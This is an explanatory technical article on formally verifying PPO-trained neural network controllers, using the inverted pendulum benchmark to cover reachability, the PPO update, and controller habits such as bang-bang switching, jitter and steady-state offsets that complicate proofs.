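# Certifying neural network controllers trained by proximal policy optimisation

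## What is being trained, and what would it mean to certify it?

A neural network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system by taking measurements of its state and returning an action, such as a motor torque or a steering angle, many times a second. Engineers often train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward in simulated runs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm of this kind. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it as a simpler alternative to earlier methods that also limit how much each update can change the network's behaviour.

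A high reward reflects only the runs that took place during training and testing. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that a reward function does not guarantee how a policy will behave, and that a policy can earn reward in ways its designers never wanted. Certifying a controller means proving mathematically that every run from a stated set of starting conditions does what the designers require.

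### The pendulum and its controller

Much of the research on such proofs uses the inverted pendulum, a ball on the end of a massless beam that a motor at the pivot tries to keep upright. In control theory the physical system is called the plant. The pendulum's equation of motion is

θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ̇)/(mL²)

where θ is the angle from the upward vertical in radians, θ̇ the angular velocity and θ̈ the angular acceleration. The ball has mass m, the beam has length L, g is the strength of gravity, c is the friction at the pivot and T is the motor's torque. The gravity term has the same sign as the lean, so a pendulum that tips a little to one side accelerates further to that side. Torque and friction appear divided by mL², the moment of inertia, because a heavier ball or a longer beam responds less to the same push.

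ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, has a pendulum benchmark with m = 0.5, L = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, set out. Gravity on Earth is nearer 9.8, so this pendulum falls slowly. With these values g/L = 2 and 1/(mL²) = 8. Writing x₁ for the angle and x₂ for the angular velocity turns the equation into a pair:

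ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = 2 sin x₁ + 8T

A torque of −0.25 sin θ cancels gravity exactly, so holding the pendulum still at any angle takes a torque of at most 0.25. Without torque, a small lean eventually grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.7 seconds.

A digital controller reads the state and computes a torque, which the motor holds until the next reading. This is called a zero-order hold. The time between readings is the control period Δ, here 0.05 s. If π is the controller, also called the policy, the torque is T = π(x(kΔ)) from time kΔ until time (k+1)Δ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The plant and controller acting on each other form the closed loop. A certificate is about this loop because even a perfectly understood network can topple a pendulum if its torques arrive at the wrong moments.

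A certification claim should therefore specify the controller's timing. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) models each action as taking effect one period after the measurement it is based on, to leave time for the computation. Sasaki and colleagues describe a pendulum network that meets its requirement when the motor holds each torque for 0.05 s but fails it when the torque follows the state continuously.

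Some proofs replace the differential equation by a step-by-step rule. The simplest such rule, forward Euler integration, multiplies the current rates of change by the control period:

θ becomes θ + 0.05 θ̇

θ̇ becomes θ̇ + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4T

This rule is an approximation. At θ = 1 with no torque, it misplaces the angle by about 0.002 rad in a single period, so a proof about the rule does not automatically carry over to the continuous pendulum. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) certify a step-by-step map that is more accurate than Euler's, and they state the extra error terms that a continuous-time proof would have to add.

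The controller itself is a short formula. A typical one has two to four inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output:

π(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Training adjusts the entries of the matrices W and vectors b, 4,417 numbers in total when there are two inputs. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result z through an activation function σ. Without σ, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear map.

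Two activation functions are most common. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. With two inputs, the 64 neurons of the first layer switch on or off along 64 straight lines, which can divide the plane of states into as many as 2,081 pieces before the second layer divides them further. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat when z is beyond about ±2. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the formula above with tanh because it keeps the policy smooth and the intermediate values bounded. During training, the formula gives only the average action, and random noise around it provides exploration. The proofs discussed here concern the network without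 the noise.

A Lipschitz constant bounds how sharply the torque can change between neighbouring states. It is a number K such that |π(x) − π(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. Neither ReLU nor tanh has a slope above 1, so multiplying the norms of the three weight matrices gives a valid K, though often one far larger than necessary. If K is 10, two states that differ by 0.01 can receive torques that differ by up to 0.1, and a torque difference of 0.1 alone separates their angular velocities by about 0.04 after one control period.

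The competition's own pendulum controller has two layers of 25 ReLU neurons and was trained by behaviour cloning (supervised imitation of an existing controller) rather than PPO. Results about it are evidence of what the tools can do with a small network, but little evidence of what PPO-trained networks are like.

These systems and their controllers are deliberately very small by the standards of modern machine learning. The researchers know the equations exactly, the controller reads the full state without noise, and the state consists of a few numbers. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none of the networks in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. A real robot also involves worn joints, camera images and a model that is only roughly right. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists realistic perception and high-dimensional or random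 plants among the open problems. The pendulum offers favourable conditions for proof, so there is little reason to expect an obstacle found there to vanish on harder systems.

### Three kinds of claim

Most of what people want to prove about a closed loop takes one of three forms, which are easier to explain using reachable sets. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can occupy at that time, starting from anywhere in a given set of initial states. If the initial states form a rectangle, for example, the reachable set is a region that moves and changes shape as each state follows its own trajectory.

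A safety claim requires that, for every initial state x(0) in a set X₀ and every time t from 0 to a horizon H, the state x(t) lies outside the unsafe set U. Equivalently, the set of states reachable from X₀ up to time H never touches U. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, explain why checking one step ahead is not enough. A car well short of an obstacle may be in a safe state now, but if it is already moving too fast to stop, a later collision is unavoidable.

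A goal-reaching claim requires that, for every x(0) in X₀, x(t) lies in the goal set at some time t no later than H. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what must hold at every step from what must hold at some step, using the temporal logic operators "globally" and "finally" respectively. Trajectories from different starting points may reach the goal at different times, but the easy way to prove the claim is to find a single time at which the whole reachable set lies inside the goal set.

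The competition's pendulum requirement has elements of both. The pendulum starts with θ between 1 and 1.175 rad, a lean of roughly 57 to 67 degrees, and with θ̇ between 0 and 0.2, so it may already be falling. From every such start, θ must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second. The controller therefore has ten control periods to pull the pendulum back slightly into this range, and must keep it there for ten more. The requirement does not cover anything after 1 second, so a controller could meet it and still let the pendulum fall over later.

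Ruling that out for good takes a convergence claim, which says that x(t) approaches the target state x\* as t grows without limit, for every initial state in some region. The full set of states from which this happens is the region of attraction. Nobody can simulate for ever, so the proof needs a different device, and the usual one is a Lyapunov function. It assigns to each state a number V(x), comparable to an energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and falling along every trajectory. For a closed loop that moves from x to g(x) in one step, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the requirement as

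V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x)

for some positive κ and every x in a set that trajectories cannot leave. Each step then multiplies V by at most 1 − κ. If κ = 0.1, twenty steps, one second on the pendulum, shrink V to about an eighth of its starting value, and V goes on shrinking towards zero. The condition refers to a single step, so a proof about all future time reduces to an inequality that one can check state by state. What comes out is normally a part of the region of attraction. States outside the certified part may converge as well.

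### Testing, proof and the three verdicts

Suppose a thousand simulated pendulums, started from random states, all behave well. This does not prove the convergence claim, because every simulation stops after a finite time. It does not prove the other two claims either, because they cover all of the infinitely many states in a rectangle and the runs test only a thousand of them.

If the starts were drawn independently at random, a thousand runs without a failure support, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure probability below about 0.3 per cent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) stress in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least 1/ε runs to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using a reinforcement learning algorithm other than PPO, and found that it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A thousand test runs of that agent would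 have about a 99 per cent chance of showing no falls. Even a very low failure rate is also an average over the starts that the tester chose to draw, whereas the claims above are about every start.

JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum*, a worked example from the makers of one of the competition's tools, contains a proof of the requirement for starting angles up to 1.175. The requirement fails if the range is widened to 1.2, because a pendulum starting from the corner where θ = 1.2 and θ̇ = 0.2 is still leaning by more than 1 rad after half a second. If the failing starts filled only a square of side 0.005 in that corner, a thousand random draws from the widened rectangle would probably miss them all. Testing the corners would find this failure, but in general the worst starting state can lie anywhere.

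Samples can contribute to a proof when combined with a Lipschitz constant for the whole closed loop. If a thousand starting states are spread evenly over the original rectangle, every state in it is within about 0.004 of one of them. If a change in the starting state changes the angle at a given time by at most ten times as much, every unsimulated run stays within about 0.04 rad of a simulated one. When the simulated runs meet the angle requirement by a larger margin than that, the unsimulated runs meet it too. The guarantee then depends on the factor of ten, which has to come from an analysis of the equations and the network.

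Verification tools supply this kind of analysis, with one of three results. *Verified* means that the tool has proved the claim for every initial state. *Falsified* means that it has found a counterexample, an initial state from which the system violates the requirement. The tool CORA begins with random simulations, because one bad run is enough to refute a claim about all runs. If a simulation violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds, since ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

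*Unknown* means that the tool has neither a proof nor a counterexample. This outcome is common because, as *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) explains, nobody can compute the exact reachable set of a general nonlinear system. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true one and is usually larger. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the true one, and the proof is sound. If the larger set touches them, the true set may or may not. A tool can tighten the over-approximation by splitting the problem into smaller pieces, but it may run out of time before it reaches an answer. Xie and Alanwar state that an unknown verdict carries no information about whether the system is safe. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned unknown for one double-pendulum network, while two other tools, CROWN-Reach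 and JuliaReach, verified the same network against the same claim.

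## How does PPO turn a reward into a controller?

PPO starts from a network with random weights and improves it by trial and error, without using the pendulum's equation of motion. A simulator applies each torque and returns the next state and a reward, and the reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designers want.

### The reward and its horizon

A standard reward for this task comes from Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, part of a widely used library of simulated training problems. With T again standing for the torque, the reward for one step is

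R = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 T²)

R is zero when the pendulum stands upright and still with no torque, and negative otherwise. A lean of 1 rad lowers R by 1 per step and hanging straight down lowers it by about 9.87, while running the motor at its limit of 2 lowers it by only 0.004. Gymnasium's pendulum differs from the competition's. Its gravity is 10 instead of 1, and each run starts at a random angle anywhere on the circle, with an angular velocity between −1 and 1, so the controller has to swing the pendulum up as well as balance it. A run lasts 200 steps of 0.05 s, or 10 s.

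What PPO tries to increase is the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually 0.99. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on then add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the discounted sum of rewards behaves roughly like a total over the next 100 steps, which is 5 s on the pendulum. The weights fall gradually, to 0.37 for a reward 5 s ahead and 0.13 for one 10 s ahead. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat γ as a way to make the learning signal less noisy while adding some bias, rather than as part of the task. The horizon in seconds also depends on the control period. If the controller acted every 0.01 s, the same γ would cover about 1 s, and restoring the original 5 s would require γ = 0.998. A policy that does well over such a horizon may still be unstable in the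 long run.

### Collecting noisy runs

At training step t, PPO draws the torque aₜ at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean π(xₜ) and standard deviation s, where xₜ is the state at that step. Without the randomness, PPO would try only one torque in each state and could not find out whether another works better. The standard deviation s is also a trainable number.

Stable Baselines3 (2026), a popular open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, reached release 2.9.0 in June 2026. Its default settings, listed in Stable Baselines3's *PPO*, are still those that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* used on simulated robots nine years earlier. Each iteration collects 2,048 steps of experience, which on the pendulum is 102 s of simulated time, or about ten runs. The spread s starts at 1.

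A Gaussian has no upper or lower limit, so some draws can fall outside the motor's range. With a mean of 0 and s = 1, nearly 5 per cent of draws fall outside the range from −2 to 2. In Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, the data-collection routine clips each draw to the motor's range before passing it to the simulator, but stores the unclipped draw for the learning step.

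### Estimating which torques were good

The rewards from a run do not show which of its 200 torques helped. PPO therefore estimates an advantage for each torque:

A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − v(x)

Here v is the value function, the expected discounted reward from state x under the current noisy policy. It is lower case because V denotes the Lyapunov function. Q(x, a) is the same expectation when the first torque is a and the policy chooses the rest. A positive advantage means that the torque was better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

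Neither function is known, so PPO trains a second network to approximate v from the rewards it has recorded. It then measures how far each step departed from that network's prediction:

δₜ = Rₜ + γ v(xₜ₊₁) − v(xₜ)

Suppose the value network gives −10 for the current state, the reward for the step is −0.25, and the network gives −9 for the next state. Then δ = −0.25 − 8.91 + 10 = 0.84, so the step went better than predicted. Some of this difference may be due to the torque, and some to errors in the value network.

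A torque's effects can take several steps to appear. Generalised advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, therefore adds up the later departures as well, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the estimate is just δₜ, which has little random variation but includes every error in the value network. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted rewards that actually followed, minus v(xₜ). Errors in v then do not bias the direction of learning, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on every later random draw. With the usual λ = 0.95, the weights fall by about 6 per cent per step, so roughly the next 17 steps, a little under a second, count most.

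The sum stops at the end of the batch of data, and the value network estimates the rewards after that. Similarly, when a run reaches the 10-second limit, Stable Baselines3 adds the discounted value of the last state to the final reward, so that PPO does not treat running out of time as the end of the task.

### The clipped update

PPO now adjusts the policy network so that torques with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It tracks the change through a ratio:

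r = p_new(a | x) / p_old(a | x)

p_old(a | x) is the probability density that the policy gave to torque a in state x when it collected the data, and p_new(a | x) is the density under the weights as they stand now. The ratio starts at 1. If the old mean was 0, s is 1 and the draw was a = 1, then moving the mean to 0.2 raises r to about 1.2, and moving it to 0.57 raises r to about 1.5.

The objective to be maximised is

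E[min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)]

E is the average over the sampled steps. The function clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) returns r if r is in the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the nearer endpoint otherwise. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and four cases show how the formula works.

| r | A | rA | clipped r times A | smaller of the two | gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
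| 1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | remains |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | remains |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | zero |

In the top row, a good torque has already become 50 per cent more likely. The term stays at 2.4 however much further r rises, so its gradient is zero and this sample no longer changes the network. In the second row, a bad torque has become more likely. The minimum selects the unclipped −3, so the gradient still pushes r down. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried the clipped term without the minimum, which removes this correction, and found that it performed extremely badly.

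With the default settings, PPO goes through the 2,048 steps ten times in groups of 64, taking 320 gradient steps in total. It then discards the data, treats the new policy as the old one and collects a fresh batch. A run of a million simulated steps repeats this cycle about 488 times.

Reusing each batch so many times is efficient but risky, and clipping makes it workable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit on the update, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

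### What clipping does and does not limit

Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from any one sample. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as limiting how strongly a single sample can influence learning. As the noise shrinks, a smaller change in the mean torque is enough to reach the clipping limit. When s = 1, shifting the mean by 0.2 raises r to 1.2 for a draw one standard deviation away. Once training has reduced s to 0.1, a shift of 0.02 has the same effect.

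Clipping does not keep the ratio inside the interval. With ε = 0.2, Wang and colleagues measured ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks. All the samples share one set of weights, so a gradient step that helps other samples can push a clipped sample's ratio further outside the interval. Depending on the task, 25 to 45 per cent of the samples they examined met the condition for this to happen.

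Even a ratio of exactly 1 does not show that the policy has stayed the same, because r compares the two densities at a single torque. Suppose the earlier draw was a = 1 and the mean moves from 0 to 2. The draw is now as far below the new mean as it was above the old one, so r is 1 again, although the controller's output has gone from zero to the motor's limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, can grow without limit while the ratio at the sampled action stays bounded. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that, in language models, actions outside the sample can drift without restriction.

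*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) shows that bounded ratios do limit a different measure, the total variation distance. But clipping alone does not ensure that the ratios stay bounded. Stable Baselines3 offers an additional limit on the KL divergence, on the grounds that clipping is not enough to prevent large updates, but this limit is off by default.

Clipping concerns only the change in the policy from one iteration to the next, and hundreds of modest changes can add up to almost any network. Clipping therefore gives certification no bound on the final weights, the network's Lipschitz constant or the torque in a particular state.

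### From the trained policy to the deployed controller

A verifier has to model the controller as it will run in use, not as it ran in training. The analysis can leave out the value network, which is needed only for training, but it has to include the policy network and the software around it.

The first change is to remove the noise, so the deployed controller normally applies the mean, a = π(x). Stable Baselines3 recommends this for continuous control, although its prediction function draws a random action by default. According to Stable Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, removing the noise often improves the reward. It is also close to essential for a proof. With the noise on, any torque within the motor's range could occur at every step, so a proof about all possible runs would have to cover a motor that behaves arbitrarily.

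PPO optimises a noisy policy, but the noise-free controller uses only that policy's mean, and the best weights for the two may differ. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) shows that in some problems, switching off the noise leaves a shortfall at least proportional to the noise level. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives conditions under which a policy trained with noise is optimal once the noise is removed, but the result is for another algorithm, C-PG. The rewards recorded during PPO training are those of the noisy policy, so it makes sense to measure the mean policy's performance separately.

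Then there are the actuator's limits. The network's output can lie well outside them, because a mean of 3 and a mean of 5 both produce a torque of 2 most of the time and so earn similar rewards. If the network outputs 5 and the verifier omits the clip, the proof is about a motor two and a half times as strong as the real one. Fortunately, two ReLU neurons reproduce the clip exactly. For an output y and limits of ±2,

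clip(y, −2, 2) = −2 + max(0, y + 2) − max(0, y − 2)

A tool that handles ReLU networks can therefore treat the limit as a small extra layer.

The inputs often need attention as well. Stable Baselines3 advises users always to normalise what the network receives, so that an angle and a velocity have similar ranges. The usual method subtracts a mean μ from each input and divides by a standard deviation d, both estimated from the training data. The first layer then computes

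W₁((x − μ)/d) + b₁ = W₁′x + b₁′

where W₁′ is W₁ with each column divided by the matching entry of d, and b₁′ = b₁ − W₁′μ. The two sides are equal, so a verifier can use the new weights and forget about the scaling, provided that μ and d stay fixed after training. If the software also cuts off extreme scaled values, the verifier needs another clip for that. Folding changes the numbers that matter in a proof. If the angle's standard deviation in training was 0.1 rad, its column of weights becomes ten times larger, and a Lipschitz constant computed from the original weights would be wrong for the real state. Output scaling works in the same way at the other end: if the network was trained to produce actions between −1 and 1, the clip goes at ±1 and a multiplication by the maximum torque follows it.

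The network for Gymnasium's pendulum receives cos θ and sin θ in place of the angle θ, along with the angular velocity θ̇. This avoids a jump in the input where the angle passes from π to −π. Sine and cosine cannot be folded into a linear layer, so a verifier that describes the plant by θ and θ̇ has to bound these two functions as well as the network.

### What the objective leaves out

A certificate proves claims about every initial state, whereas the E in PPO's objective is an average over the steps in the batch, so states that the policy rarely visits have little influence on the weights. For example, a million training steps contain 5,000 runs of 200 steps. With Gymnasium's random starts, only about 14 of those runs would begin inside a rectangle the size of the competition's initial set, although others may pass through it later.

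An average can also rise while the worst case gets worse. For example, one policy might score −160 in every run, while a second scores −140 in 99 runs out of 100 and −1,900 in the remaining one, which is close to what a pendulum left hanging for 10 s would score. The second policy's average is −157.6, so it counts as better even though it fails in one run out of 100.

The objective does not include smoothness either. Gymnasium's reward penalises the size of the torque but not how quickly it changes. A torque that flips between 2 and −2 every 0.05 s incurs the same torque penalty as a steady torque of 2, and is penalised more only to the extent that it shakes the pendulum. The standard PPO loss has no penalty for rapid changes in torque, though designers can add one.

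Finally, nothing requires the pendulum to come to rest exactly at the target. The reward is highest there, but nothing makes a network trained on samples output exactly zero at the upright position. Suppose that, near upright, a controller for the competition's pendulum behaves like T = 0.01 − θ − θ̇. The small constant makes the pendulum settle at a lean of about 0.013 rad, less than one degree. Under Gymnasium's reward, the total discounted penalty for staying there indefinitely is about 0.02, compared with 9.87 for a single step spent hanging down, so removing the offset would barely increase the reward that PPO maximises. But the pendulum does not converge to the upright position, so no Lyapunov function with its zero there can exist.

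## Which habits of trained controllers stand in the way of a proof?

PPO's objective leaves much of a controller's behaviour unspecified, and trained networks often have habits that make a proof harder. Torques jump between the motor's limits or jitter from one step to the next, the system settles slightly off target, and the controller does badly in states that training rarely covered. Researchers have documented some of these habits in PPO controllers. For the rest, the best evidence comes from other reinforcement learning algorithms, and it applies to PPO only if the habit has the same cause there.

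### Torques that jump between the limits

A bang-bang controller, which uses only the two extreme actions, can earn a high reward because torque enters the pendulum's equation linearly. Over one short control period, an extra unit of torque changes the future reward by roughly the same amount b, however much torque the motor is already applying. If the reward doesn't penalise torque, the best choice is the upper limit when b is positive and the lower limit when b is negative. Gymnasium's reward subtracts 0.001T², so the best torque maximises bT − 0.001T², which gives T = 500b. The motor's limits are ±2, so the best torque is at a limit whenever the magnitude of b exceeds 0.004. This threshold is low, since at a lean of 1 rad, an extra 0.01 rad lowers the reward by 0.02 in a single step.

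In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard condition for optimal control in continuous time, to derive how the optimal action depends on the action cost. Without an action cost, the optimal action is at one of its limits except where b is exactly zero. A cost proportional to the action's size makes zero a third possible value, and a squared cost generally leads to intermediate actions.

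They then tested how much performance a controller loses if it can use only the limits. Their tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated machines, and ranged from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a four-legged robot run. They used four algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) and trained two versions of the controller with each. One version drew actions from the usual Gaussian, and the other chose only the maximum or minimum for each motor, with probabilities that depended on the state. The two-valued policies generally did about as well as the Gaussian ones, but did worse where the reward penalised large actions. On the cart, for example, they swung the pole up and balanced it but kept incurring the penalty for full-strength pushes.

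For PPO, this comparison shows that extreme actions are enough to earn the reward, but not that an ordinary Gaussian PPO policy ends up using them. Seyde and colleagues' direct evidence of which actions Gaussian policies use comes from another algorithm, MPO, whose actions they recorded over 1,000 steps. Its Gaussian policies mostly chose values near the limits when spinning an object with a finger, walking on two legs or running on four. On the cart-pole task, which has an action penalty, MPO used extreme actions to swing the pole up and near-zero ones to balance it.

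There is some evidence for PPO itself. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a toy problem in which each action is added to the state, so the right action is the remaining distance to the goal. They trained PPO alongside DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which use a network to estimate Q(x, a) and push the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. The agents tended to learn a policy close to a two-valued step function, which made the actions oscillate around the goal. The published plot is for TD3, but the other algorithms responded similarly. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) reports that PPO, when controlling a real water tank, appeared after 5,000 samples to settle on always applying the maximum input, rather than switching between two limits, and still failed the task after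 15,000.

Action penalties reduce the habit but can hurt performance. When Seyde and colleagues penalised the size of MPO's actions and the changes between them, the actions became smaller and smoother, but the four-legged robot scored lower on its original task. On tasks with infrequent rewards, the penalty led Gaussian agents to minimise effort instead of exploring, so they earned no reward.

Bang-bang control is often provably optimal for problems that require reaching a target in the shortest time, so such switching is not always a training fault. However, an optimal controller may still be hard to verify.

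A controller that switches between two torques is hard to verify near the line where it switches. Well away from that line, the torque is constant, which is easy for a verifier to handle. Suppose a controller for the competition's pendulum switches between −1 and 1. If a set of states straddles the switching line, one control period can push angular velocities within the set apart by 0.8 rad/s. A tool can split the set along the line and follow the two pieces separately, but if every piece straddled the line again in each of the 20 control periods, the tool would end up with about a million pieces.

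### Torques that jitter

A controller can stay well within its limits and still switch actions at every step. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, define action oscillation as choosing different actions in consecutive steps although the states differ only slightly. Their experiments used SAC and DQN with discrete actions. They say the problem gets little attention because researchers usually judge a policy by its cumulative reward alone, which applies to PPO too.

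Jitter barely changes the reward because the plant smooths it out. If the torque on the competition's pendulum alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 every 0.05 s, the angular velocity swings by 0.04 rad/s and the angle by only about 0.0005 rad. Under Gymnasium's reward formula, the torque and the resulting motion together lower the reward by less than 0.0001 per step.

To measure jitter, Mysore and colleagues split the sequence of actions into its frequencies and computed

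Sm = (2/(n f_s)) Σ Mᵢ fᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the sampling frequency. A constant action scores zero, and large, fast oscillations score high. Scores from different tasks are not comparable.

Mysore and colleagues were motivated by problems with a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. An earlier project, Neuroflight, trained controllers with PPO and a reward carefully designed to encourage smooth control, but the motor signals still oscillated enough to overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. When Mysore and colleagues flew the best Neuroflight controller against a conventional, hand-tuned one, the two followed the pilot's commands almost equally well, with mean errors of 5.19 and 5.01 degrees per second. But the PPO controller scored 0.0043 and drew 22.87 amps, while the conventional one scored 0.0004 and drew 8.07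 amps. Controllers trained with CAPS, the smoothness penalty the paper introduced, drew 4.86 amps on average, although their tracking error rose to 9.28 degrees per second.

Kwak and Hwang (2026) give more recent figures in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*. They trained PPO and SAC with Stable Baselines3 on six Gymnasium tasks, then trained PPO again with their own smoothness penalty. The table gives the mean scores, where lower is smoother.

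| Task | PPO | SAC | PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.309 | 0.289 | 0.221 |
| Pendulum | 0.383 | 0.421 | 0.318 |
| Reacher | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.028 |
| Ant | 1.497 | 1.715 | 1.092 |
| Hopper | 1.709 | 0.856 | 0.179 |
| Walker | 1.764 | 0.823 | 0.345 |

PPO is about twice as jittery as SAC on Hopper and Walker, two simulated legged robots, and slightly smoother on the pendulum. On Hopper, the penalty (last column) removed about 90 per cent of the jitter, while the average return fell from 2,902 to 2,691, a small drop compared with the spread of 929. On Walker, the return rose. Most of the jitter on these two tasks therefore did not increase the reward. On the pendulum, the penalty removed only 17 per cent of the jitter, perhaps because swinging up and catching a pendulum requires quick changes of torque.

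PPO controllers jitter, but the cause is less clear. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces jitter to the network that estimates Q, arguing that if its gradients point in different directions at neighbouring states, they push the policy towards different actions there. *POISE* (2026) supports this explanation. It changed only how TD3 trains that network, and reduced the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by a factor of 5.9 on average over six tasks. The explanation does not carry over to PPO, because PPO's value network takes only the state as input and PPO never follows a gradient of estimated value with respect to the action.

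Jitter makes it harder for a verifier to bound the network's output over a set of states. If the torque changes a lot between similar states, the network is steep, and even a small set of states produces a wide range of torques. For example, if we ignore gravity and consider only the angular velocity of the competition's pendulum, a torque of −4θ̇ multiplies the velocity by 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6 in each control period. The velocity changes sign, and a set of velocities centred on zero shrinks. A crude tool that records the range of possible torques, but not which torque goes with which velocity, has to allow for the worst combination, so it multiplies the width of the set by 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6. After ten periods the true set has shrunk to 0.6 per cent of its original width, while the computed set is about 14,000 times wider than at the start.

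If the slope is steeper than 5, the factor falls below −1 and the true velocities grow as well, overshooting further each time until the torque reaches a limit or the network's output levels off. Some jitter may therefore be real small-scale instability, which a better tool cannot remove.

A smoothness score is only indirect evidence about the network. It is computed from the actions in recorded runs, so a network with a low score can still be steep in places those runs never reached.

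### A resting point that misses the target

Gymnasium's reward barely penalises a small offset, even one larger than the 0.013 rad in the earlier example. A pendulum resting at a lean of 0.05 rad, about 3 degrees, loses 0.05² = 0.0025 per step for the angle and less than 0.0001 for the torque that holds it there. A pendulum hanging straight down loses 9.87 per step, as much as the leaning one loses in nearly 4,000 steps, or more than three minutes. Over a 10-second run, the offset lowers the return by about 0.5. Kwak and Hwang's PPO controllers averaged −169.4 on this task with a standard deviation of 93.4, so nobody would notice the offset in the returns.

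Squaring the penalty makes matters worse because, near the target, the gain from slightly reducing a lean of θ is proportional to θ, so it shrinks with the offset. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, measured the effect using DDPG and a simulated car that has to keep a set distance from the car ahead. With a squared penalty, the trained controller settled 0.27 m from the correct distance. Its total reward was −9.24, only about 1.3 per cent worse than the −9.12 scored by a numerical optimiser that ended almost exactly on target. When the penalty used absolute values, which keep the same slope down to zero, the error fell to 0.003 m, but the car's acceleration changed more abruptly.

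Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022) also worked with DDPG. In *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, they attribute lasting offsets to approximate policies and limited training time, which affect PPO equally. An offset can also appear only after training. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a learned aircraft controller with a steady error in real flight that was not consistently present in the simulator. Several changes to the controller and its training reduced the error, but none eliminated it.

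The measurements for PPO are less direct. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a point, Kwak and Hwang found a mean distance between the arm's tip and the target of 0.90 cm under plain PPO, and 0.62 cm with their smoothness penalty, which discourages jitter. A mean distance can include jitter and the approach to the target as well as a fixed offset. Since the penalty cut the distance by nearly a third, a fixed offset is unlikely to account for all of the original 0.90 cm.

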